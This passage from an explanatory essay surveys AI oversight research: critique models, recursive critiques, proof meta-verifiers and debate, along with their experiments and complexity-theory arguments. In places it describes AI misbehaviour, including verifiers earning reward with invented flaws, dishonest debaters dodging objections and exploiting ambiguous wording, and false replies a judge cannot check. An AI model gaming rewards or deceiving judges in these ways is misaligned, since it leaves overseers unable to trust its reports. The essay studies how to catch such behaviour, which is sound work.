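The paper's appendix contains a less favourable result. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. One AI critique of each solution did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, since they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic a single attempt. Still, this experiment and the early one with pairs of summaries come closest to testing whether critiques help people reach the right verdict, and neither showed a clear improvement. The evidence from these years that critiques help people find flaws is much stronger than the evidence that they help people choose the right answer.

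### Critics since 2025

The models in those experiments are long out of date. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CriticGPT that reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. It can search the whole codebase and run programs. A model given these abilities caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than it did without them, so a critic with better evidence can improve on both sides of the 2024 trade-off.

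Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They weigh the benefit of a correct comment against the cost of checking it and the damage done by a false one. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, S what a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking and F the damage from a false alarm, the comment is worth showing when

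p·S − V − (1 − p)·F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F).

The value of a single critique depends heavily on how long it takes to check. If catching a real bug saves an hour and a false alarm wastes ten minutes on top of the checking time, a comment that takes 5 minutes to check is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If checking takes 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 71%. If checking takes longer than the hour it could save, no comment is worth showing, even if it is certain to be correct.

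In OpenAI's daily work, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. A change doesn't prove that the comment was correct, but the programmers knew their own code and had little reason to make changes they disagreed with. With a small fraction of the compute used to write the code, the reviewer also caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. When the researchers cut its compute, its performance fell faster on code written by AI than on code written by people, which is a little worrying for a method meant to check AI output.

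Mathematics provides some of the best recent evidence that judging a critique is easier than producing an answer. Marro and colleagues had eight models write questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. People or other models then ruled on the errors alleged. Rulings by GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering, produced nearly the same ranking of the models as human rulings did. The researchers also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. Every model agreed with it about critiques between 88% and 96% of the time, while the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%.

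The same experiment gives a minimum for how much the critics missed. Among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question that had survived criticism, 160 pairs were incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was wrong. Nearly all of the incompatible pairs involved weaker models. But two models could argue over a critique for up to five turns each before the ruling, so we can't attribute all of the judges' accuracy to the first critique.

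Science papers rarely have flaws as clear as a wrong step in a proof. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers and inflated minor issues, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

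These ratings measure the quality of the criticisms a reviewer makes, not how many errors it misses. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 91 errors in published papers, all confirmed by the papers' own authors. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of any model's reports were correct. Newer models may do far better, but a critic can write excellent reviews and still miss the one error that invalidates a paper.

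### Favourable judges and favourable training

Most of these studies used judges who were well placed to check the critic's claims. The labellers could look up a disputed sentence in the passage, the programmers knew their own code, and Kim and colleagues matched each paper to a scientist in its field.

Recognition can be much weaker elsewhere, even among experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors planted in the assessments and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. These people saw answers, not critiques, and a critique that quotes the disputed line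 should be easier to check. But the results show that people can examine an error without recognising it.

The critics' training was also favourable. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate human-written critiques, so it was unlikely to raise an objection that no labeller would have thought of. McAleese and colleagues rewarded their critic for high ratings, but most ratings came from people who had planted the bug themselves, so a persuasive critique that missed it was unlikely to rank well. Marro and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, used existing models without training them to persuade the judges.

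Rewarding a critic for useful feedback does not necessarily make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic commented on another model's answers to help that model improve them. Training made the comments more helpful, but the critic's ability to recognise correct answers lagged until the researchers changed the method to train both. They could measure this failure because they knew the correct answers, but a developer who needs a critic for answers that nobody can evaluate doesn't know them.

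## The case for judging critiques of critiques

When a judge can't check a critique, another model can criticise it, and the judge can rule on that counter-critique instead. If the counter-critique is also too hard to check, a further model can criticise that, and so on. The hope is that each critique is easier to judge than the one it attacks, so the judge eventually reaches one they can check.

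Suppose a critic objects that a long proof applies a theorem about finite sets to a set that may be infinite. A judge who can't follow the proof can't tell whether this is true. A second model replies that the set must be finite, because page 12 defines it as the whole numbers that divide 360. The judge can confirm this by reading that one definition and using school arithmetic.

### Assistants that help to train assistants

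In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed stacking AI assistance in this way and called it recursive reward modelling. Ordinary reward modelling, as in RLHF, breaks down when people can't evaluate the model's output. Leike and colleagues would therefore start with a model, A₁, whose work people can evaluate unaided. Once trained, A₁ helps people evaluate the work of a more capable model, A₂, which then helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

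One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft to rate it would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. A critique is one form of such assistance.

The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always true. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so judging an answer can be as hard as working it out. They propose also requiring an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

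People also have to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out. If nobody checks the novel's dialogue, training may push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide the evaluation while another criticises the proposal by naming aspects it omits. The second model is then criticising a method of evaluation rather than the novel, which is already close to criticising a critique.

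### P, NP and the levels above them

Leike and colleagues and Saunders and colleagues both use complexity theory to study how far judging critiques of critiques could go. Following Irving and colleagues, they compare the judge to a computer with limited time and the AI models to computers with unlimited power, then consider which problems the judge can settle with the models' help.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Leike and colleagues give the example of whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Nobody knows a method that always finds such a trip in polynomial time, but anyone can check a proposed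 trip by following it. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

The polynomial hierarchy continues upward from NP. An NP problem asks whether there exists something that passes a quick check. At the next level, the question is whether there exists something that passes a quick check for all possible replies to it. Each further level adds another "there exists" or "for all", in alternation. (Every level also has a mirror image in which the two are swapped.)

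Chess illustrates the alternation, although a chessboard has a fixed size and the theory concerns problems that can grow without limit. A judge who can recognise checkmate but is otherwise a poor player can confirm that White has checkmate in one move by looking at the position after that move. White can force checkmate in two moves if there is a first move such that, for every Black reply, there is a second White move that gives checkmate. To test this, one player proposes the first move, an opponent picks the best defence, and the first player answers it. The judge again looks at one final position.

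In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues assign training methods to levels of this hierarchy. In the statements below, *a* is an answer, *c* is a critique and *d* is a counter-critique. ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

| Level | What people provide | Statement | What the judge must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Demonstrations of the task | None: the problem is in P | Produce the answer |
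| 1 | Evaluations of answers, as in RLHF | ∃a: the judge finds a correct | Check the answer |
| 2 | Evaluations of critiques | ∃a ∀c: the judge does not accept c as a valid critique of a | Check a critique |
| 3 | Evaluations of counter-critiques | ∃a ∀c ∃d: the judge accepts d as refuting c | Check a counter-critique |

At level 2, the judge no longer has to evaluate the whole answer. Developers reward the proposer for answers that have no critique the judge would accept. Saunders and colleagues also place at this level a two-step form of recursive reward modelling, in which the judge still evaluates the answer but with a critic's help. At level 3, developers train a model to criticise critiques, and an answer succeeds if every critique of it has a reply that satisfies the judge. Longer exchanges correspond to higher levels, and debate of unrestricted length corresponds to a larger complexity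 class called PSPACE.

No judge checks every possible critique, so the "for all" depends on the critic. If a well-trained critic looks for the best objection and the judge rejects it, the developers assume that every other objection would fail too. That assumption can be wrong if the critic misses a good objection, just as White's false claim goes unrefuted when Black overlooks the one good defence.

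The theory also assumes that the judge's final check is quick and correct at every level. It implies that a judge with fixed abilities can settle harder problems when the exchange is one step longer, not that a counter-critique is easier to judge than a critique. Leike and colleagues are encouraged that almost every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only finitely many alternations. But the objects in those statements can be any size, so a judge with limited time may be unable to perform the final check.

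We therefore need experiments to tell whether people find higher levels easier. After getting weak results from judging summaries by critiques alone, Saunders and colleagues suggested a more interesting test using a logic problem from level 2, where a model can easily learn to recognise a valid critique but not a correct answer.

### Recursive self-critiquing

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the claim most directly. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or engineering. Most had experience of full-time data labelling. The participants worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, covering English reading, Chinese reading, mathematics, puzzles about figures, and the reasoning section of the civil service test.

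Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. A first-level critic saw two such answers, compared them and chose an answer of their own. A second-level critic saw the same two answers and two critiques of them, and also chose an answer. These critiques are broader than the ones considered so far, which each state a specific flaw, because they end with the critic's own answer to the question.

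Accuracy rose with each level on all five sets. The gain could reflect the extra work, because a second-level verdict requires two answers, two critiques and a final judgement. Wen and colleagues therefore compared second-level verdicts with majority votes that took about the same effort, either among five people's answers or among three first-level critiques. The last column gives the better of the two votes.

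| Questions | Answer alone | First-level critique | Second-level critique | Best vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Wen and colleagues count this as a success for the second level, which beat a vote among five answers on every set. But it gained little over the better vote. One question out of 64 is about 1.6 percentage points, so the gain was at most one question on four of the five sets, and two or three questions in mathematics.

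A weaker baseline took the majority vote of all the verdicts the second-level critics had read. The second-level critics beat it by 3 to 9 points on every set, so they were not just following the majority.

The work also seemed to get easier. Average time fell on four of the sets (from 17.8 minutes to 10.3 on Chinese reading, for example) but rose slightly on mathematics. These times cover only the person at the last level, not the time spent producing what they read. On all five sets, confidence, rated on a five-point scale, was higher at the second level than among people answering alone.

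The researchers added a third level for two question sets. Accuracy rose to 67.2% on English reading and 93.8% on mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes that used equal effort. Each gain amounts to about two questions.

### When AI models write the lower levels

For oversight, the more important case is people judging work they could not have done. Wen and colleagues gave the same participants harder questions in mathematics and English, on which two versions of the Qwen2.5 language model outperformed them. The model wrote the answers and all the critiques below the level being tested, and a person gave the final verdict. The figures in brackets are the AI's accuracy one level below.

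| Questions and model | People alone | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

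In ten of the twelve comparisons, people did better than the AI output they were judging, so they evidently added something, even on questions too hard for most of them. This result means more than the large improvement over people working alone, which is unsurprising because a participant could copy the AI.

The evidence for going beyond the second level is weaker. In three of the four settings, people were less accurate at the third level than at the second. The differences are only a few questions and may be due to chance, but accuracy no longer rises steadily as it did in the all-human experiment. Confidence hardly changed, and people took less time in two settings and more in the other two.

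The last experiment used only AI models. Across five standard question sets, critiques at all levels mostly did not improve much on the models' first answers. On questions where those first answers were usually wrong, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in mathematics rose slightly with each level, from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on hard science questions rose from 19.7% to 24.4% after one critique, then fell to 22.6% and stayed there.

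A breakdown by input helps explain why. Qwen's first-level critic largely repeated whatever its inputs agreed on. It was right 98.4% of the time when both of the answers it read were right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. When one was right and the other wrong, it scored 55.5%, hardly better than picking one at random, and the higher levels did no better.

People may have done better partly because different people make different mistakes, so a new person can notice what the last one missed. Copies of one model are more likely to miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues recommend training models to identify critical errors and making their critiques more diverse. Both models were small and date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what the best critics of late 2026 could do.

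None of these experiments involved a hostile counter-critique. Human critics were instructed to be objective and to weigh strengths and weaknesses fairly, and AI critics were prompted to identify the correct answer. Critics at every level could agree with both sides or reject both, and nobody gained anything by restoring a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues name this as the main difference from debate. Their results support asking a critic who is trying to help for a second opinion on a critique, but they leave open what happens when the counter-critic is trying to win.

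### Checking whether the reported flaws are real

A more practical reason for a second level comes from training critics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to verify mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, or 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematical experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their score:

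R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a score of 0 to a proof that deserves 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the flaw it describes. Training would then produce a verifier that scores proofs reliably but gives unreliable reasons for its scores.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. To train it, they had experts rate the verifier's critiques. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score supported only by invented flaws gets no reward. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

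The improvement is probably real, but the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the researchers had just trained the verifier to earn high ratings from it. Independent expert ratings would have been better evidence. The meta-verifier is also instructed not to penalise missed errors. If the verifier reports no flaws in a plainly wrong proof, the meta-verifier must treat that analysis as reasonable, and only the score reward penalises the verifier. This makes the second check much narrower than verifying a proof, which is presumably part of why it is easier.

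The meta-verifier has the same loophole. It writes an analysis before giving its rating, but its reward depends only on the format of its response and how close its rating is to the experts'. It could therefore correctly reject a critique for an invented reason, and no third model checks for this.

In the last two rounds of training, the second check replaced human labelling altogether. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every reported flaw several times. If a majority of reviews upheld enough of the lowest-scoring analyses, the proof received that low score. If no reported flaw was upheld, it received a 1. The researchers left the remaining proofs out or sent them to experts. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. So the method can run for a while without people, but experts had first supplied labels for both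 the verifier and the meta-verifier, on competition problems they were able to judge.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties the second check more closely to the truth. Experts marked where each proof of a university-level problem failed. They separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix, because the first mistake in a proof is often not the one that ruins it. A meta-verifier then compared the verifier's critique with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

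When Kong and colleagues rewarded a verifier only for correct verdicts, it rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When they also rewarded it for sound reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted about as many valid proofs as before. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference is a handful of proofs at most. Still, the result suggests that checking a critic's reasons can improve its verdicts as well as its explanations.

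They also measured how often a verdict is right for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but that figure fell to 55.1% when the meta-verifier also had to accept its reasons. The critique was therefore inadequate in about a quarter of its correct rejections. The model also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. Those proofs needed a counter-critique explaining why the supposed error didn't matter.

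Other researchers are extending this kind of check beyond mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learns from a limited set of human critiques to score AI critiques where no human critique exists. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a similar model that derives key points from human critiques and checks AI critiques against them. For images, *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) adds a second model that scores whether a verifier has identified genuine problems. Checks based on human critiques may undervalue real flaws that no human critic would have noticed, which are the flaws people most need AI help to find.

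### Why a higher level might not be easier

Leike and colleagues require each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. Summarising a novel's plot clearly meets that requirement. But if one capable model writes the answer, the critique and the counter-critique, it works on the same subject with the same knowledge each time, and nothing ensures that the counter-critique is simpler than the answer. In Irving and colleagues' example of the thousand-page proof, the reply to the critique relied on another theorem and another definition that the judge had never seen.

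More levels of critique may also add nothing if the model repeats its own mistakes. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model wrote ten solutions to each programming problem and 64 critiques of each solution, but choosing the solution with the most favourable critiques brought no improvement. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues more generally that models revising their own output without outside information settle on a text that may be fluent, consistent and wrong. This goes a little too far, since a model can find a mistake in a sum by doing it again, but the argument is more convincing for mistakes the model makes every time.

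Those who favour higher levels can answer that the difficulty of the judge's task is what matters, however capable the writer is. The critic has already searched the whole answer, so the next model and the judge can concentrate on one alleged flaw. Shao and colleagues found that reviewing reported flaws was easier than finding them and took models fewer examples to learn. Wen and colleagues suggest that higher levels shift people's attention from details to general principles, and that people are better at comparing two judgements than at making one from scratch.

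There is also evidence that a model can criticise its own work usefully. In DeepSeek's hardest tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It typically identified the genuine flaws in solutions to problems it had not fully solved, while its complete solutions passed all 64 of its own checks. Experts assessed the final proofs. This is strong evidence against the claim that self-criticism is useless, although the model had learned to criticise from expert scores and part of its reward was for assessing itself accurately.

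Errors might still build up over many levels, which Leike and colleagues call an important open question. If each of ten levels had an independent 5% chance of introducing a mistake that nothing later corrected, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40%. They hope that groups of models, or models trained to look for earlier mistakes, could keep these errors under control. Trust could then pass from each assistant to the next, as in a proof by induction. But such a proof must show that the step from one level to the next always works, which is still disputed here.

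A counter-critique works best when it directs the judge to something smaller and simpler, such as the definition on page 12. A model that is trying to help has good reason to choose this kind of reply, but a model rewarded for restoring the answer has that reason only if replies the judge can check succeed more often than replies the judge can't.

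## The case for a debate that runs until the judge can check the point in dispute

Proponents of debate would let the critic attack the counter-critique, and the two keep responding to each other until they disagree about a point small enough for the judge to check. A proposer rewarded for successfully defending its answer may still reply with a falsehood that the judge can't assess. But the critic is rewarded for exposing it, so the falsehood helps the proposer only if the debate stops too early or the critic can't show what is wrong.

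Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of a scheme by Christiano, his colleague at OpenAI, for breaking complex questions into smaller ones that a language model could answer honestly. In a debate, the two sides break the question down by choosing what to dispute.

### The rules of the game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models see a question and each states an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.

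The debates are for training. Afterwards, a model can answer without a debate, since training should have taught it to give answers it could defend. People don't have to judge every debate, because developers can train another model to predict human verdicts, as in RLHF.

A debater loses if it abandons an argument that is going badly. In the holiday example, the debater that recommended Alaska would lose if it responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, because it would be conceding that Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument. A complete case for Alaska would cover the weather, the flights, the beaches and every objection to each, and would soon have more branches than anyone could read.

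Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, so a novice can't judge it by looking at the board. The novice can still count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and the result is evidence about the moves that led to it. The players have to be about equally strong, and in debate one model can play both sides to meet this condition.

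### Solving a small debate backwards

Take again the long proof that the judge can't follow, which applies a theorem about finite sets to a set that may be infinite. This time, suppose the proof fails because page 12 defines the set as all the multiples of 360.

The proposer moves first, and can say that the proof works or admit that it doesn't. If the proposer says it works, the critic can object that the set may be infinite or complain about a misprint on page 3. The proposer can easily show that the misprint is harmless. If the critic objects about the set, the proposer can concede or reply that Lemma 7 shows the set is finite. That reply is false, but the judge can't assess Lemma 7. The critic then has one more message, and can let the reply stand or quote page 12.

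We can solve such a game by working backward from the last move. There the critic wins by quoting page 12, since anyone can see that 360, 720, 1,080 and so on never run out. The proposer therefore loses whether it appeals to Lemma 7 or gives in, so the critic should raise the objection about the set instead of the misprint. Since claiming that the proof works leads to defeat, the proposer does better to admit at the start that it doesn't.

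If the debate ended one message earlier, the judge would have an objection and a confident reply, could check neither, and might well accept the reply because nobody had answered it. The false counter-critique would then win, so the critic would have no reason to raise the objection, and the proposer would do best to open by claiming that the proof works. The extra message reverses the best strategy for both sides. In the chains of attacks that Dung studied, the last message stands regardless of its content, but in the full debate it stands only if it is true, because the judge can look up what it claims.

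The longer debate protects honest proposers. In the original example, the proposer could answer the objection by quoting page 12, which made the set finite, and the critic could not change the text of that page.

In a larger tree, every false statement needs a reply that exposes it, and these replies must lead to something the judge can check before the messages run out. Irving and colleagues suggest testing for this by asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If judges are still switching sides at the end, the debate isn't working.

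Some questions never reach a point the judge can check, such as what happened to the trial's missing patients when there is no death registry. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if that debater can defend the claim that the debate can't settle the question. Otherwise, a debater could win every debate by saying that nobody can know the answer.

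### The PSPACE result and its assumptions

The same reasoning applies to trees far too large to draw. Debate of unrestricted length corresponds to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer after a polynomial number of statements.

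The proof is short. By a standard theorem, the answer to any yes-or-no question q in PSPACE is "yes" exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where H is a quick procedure that returns 1 or 0. Let H be the judge, and let the debater arguing for "yes" choose x₁, x₃ and every other odd-numbered statement while the opponent chooses the rest. If the answer is "yes", the first debater can force H to return 1, much as White can force checkmate in the chess example. If the answer is "no", the opponent can force a 0. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the underlying idea to work on theoretical models of computation by Chandra and others in 1981.

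This kind of debate could settle a dispute over how many primes there are below 2³⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Suppose one debater gives a false count. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so at least one of them is false, and the opponent points to it. The debaters split that half again, and after 300 splits they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test that one number.

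But no computer could take the honest side in this debate, because the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2¹⁵⁰ steps to find the true count. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computation, which lets them find the true count and know which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

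The theorem also assumes optimal play, meaning that a debater with a winning reply always finds it. Barnes, who led OpenAI's later experiments on debate, explained why this matters in a 2021 interview on Filan's AI safety research podcast. The judge has to accept every unchallenged statement as correct, so a transcript is convincing only if the opponent would have challenged any false statement. Training might not produce such opponents. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a model that starts lying again.

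The remaining assumption is that the judge is right about the last point. H never makes a mistake, but people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They may also have to rule on claims whose terms they don't understand. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters agree that a "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but disagree about whether the free functor is unique. Someone who knows no category theory can still see that it must be unique. Experiments are needed to test whether people can do this reliably, without a debater slipping in a step that only looks logical.

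Proponents have since shown how little the judge needs to read. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step it is, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of s simple logical steps, that takes at most

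log₂(s) + 3

bits, or about 43 for a trillion steps. For inputs of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits however hard the problem is. That seems to leave out a constant factor that depends on the problem, but several times as many would still be very few. They again assume debaters with unlimited computation, and list weaker debaters as an open problem.

### A debate about pixels

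In 2018, language models were too weak to test debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six non-black pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could lie about a pixel.

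With six pixels and both debaters committed to a digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the researchers counted a picture as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit.

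In a variant for people, the debaters could say anything about a picture of a cat or a dog but could reveal only one pixel. Irving and colleagues found in informal games that the honest player tended to win, because each lie needed another to support it. A player who claimed the cat's green eye was a blade of grass then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. In both games the dispute ended at a pixel whose colour nobody could fake, but arguments in words rarely end with evidence that clear.

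### Physics questions and evasive debaters

A team at OpenAI tried debates in words during the second half of 2019, using people in place of AI models. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, their 2020 account of the work, describe debates over questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which are short and need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same. The floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water, and that is what it turns into, since the air weighs almost nothing.)

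One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Both understood the physics much better than the judge. The researchers aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, which a small improvement over unaided judges would not have shown.

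In the first debates, the debaters freely exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. Workers from an online marketplace judged them, often in a hurry. The researchers therefore switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

Dishonest debaters could keep the debate away from the flaw, though in theory the honest debater can direct it there. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "density varying" meant and added an unrelated question. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. Dishonest debaters also did well when they framed the problem first, because the honest debater then spent the debate attacking that framing instead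 of offering a better one.

Barnes told Filan that better reading comprehension would not be enough to solve this. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a careful listener who knows no physics still can't tell which alleged mistake to pursue.

### Fixed rounds

Barnes and colleagues therefore replaced free text with rounds. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, so neither can impose a framework on the other. Each argument has two to four claims and at most 250 characters. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection, which adds it to the argument, or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

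Their example is a dispute over how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine and the honest debater says eight. In the next round, they argue about the primes up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five and the honest one says four. In the last round, they argue about the primes "between 5 and 10", where the dishonest debater claims two and the honest one says one. The judge only has to notice that 7 is prime and that 6, 8, 9 and 10 are not.

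Multiple rounds make it much harder to evade an objection, because a debater who ignores one has in effect conceded it. But short claims are often ambiguous out of context. For example, "between 5 and 10" could include 5. There would then be two primes in the range, but the debater would have counted 5 twice.

### Whether an objection matters

Under these rules the judge compares the claim alone with the claim plus the objection, and chooses whichever is more accurate and helpful. They don't have to decide whether the objection refutes the claim.

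In the trial with missing patients, the claim "the drug cut deaths by a fifth" is clearly more helpful when followed by "but this ignores the patients who dropped out". A misprint in the proposer's report would also be a real flaw, but mentioning it wouldn't help. If the debaters disagree about whether an objection matters, the defender can challenge it, and they debate its importance in the next round.

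The critic in the trial would presumably win under this rule even if the registry later supported the drug, which seems harsh on a proposer who was right. But the proposer could have made the narrower claim that deaths were lower among the patients the researchers followed. The rule rewards proposers for stating how uncertain they are.

The drawback is that the judge has to interpret concessions. When a debate ends because no challenged objections remain, the judge is supposed to assume that a full debate would probably have led them to accept each conceded objection. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this assumption is wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to try any objection with a better chance of success. The honest debater will challenge it only if challenging it offers better odds of winning than conceding. The meaning of a concession therefore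 depends on the debaters' strategies, which depend on how they expect the judge to interpret concessions.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's follow-up from December 2020, the judge instead chooses the better of two answers to a question. This avoids arguments over whether a claim such as "the King of France is bald" is false or merely odd when France has no king. But "better" can mean many things. Barnes told Filan about a competitive debate in which one team argued that the judges should choose its side because doing so would make debating more fun and so benefit students. An AI debater might similarly argue about the consequences of the verdict instead of the question.

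### True statements that mislead together

An argument can also reach a false conclusion from true claims. In the ice cube example, a dishonest debater could say that ice takes up more room than the water it melts into, that the cube will therefore shrink, and that the water level must fall. The cube does shrink, but only by as much as was sticking out of the water. An honest debater who has to choose one of the supporting claims to attack won't find a false one.

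Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can make this question the next topic and explain what the true claims leave out. But answering it requires assessing the whole argument, which narrowing the dispute was meant to spare the judge. Further rounds can break the question into smaller parts, but if no rounds are left, the judge has to answer it unaided.

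### Questions for isolated copies

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In another physics debate, about an iceberg containing air, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does sink and push aside more water, or the ice and the air together, which push aside the same amount as before. The tub would overflow only if the combined amount increased. When the honest debater attacked one part of the argument, the dishonest debater adopted whichever meaning made that part true.

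Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no access to the debate after that point, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient. If it answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater can point out that the total displacement need not have increased. If it includes the air, the honest debater can point out that the air escaped and didn't sink. If it answers inconsistently, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

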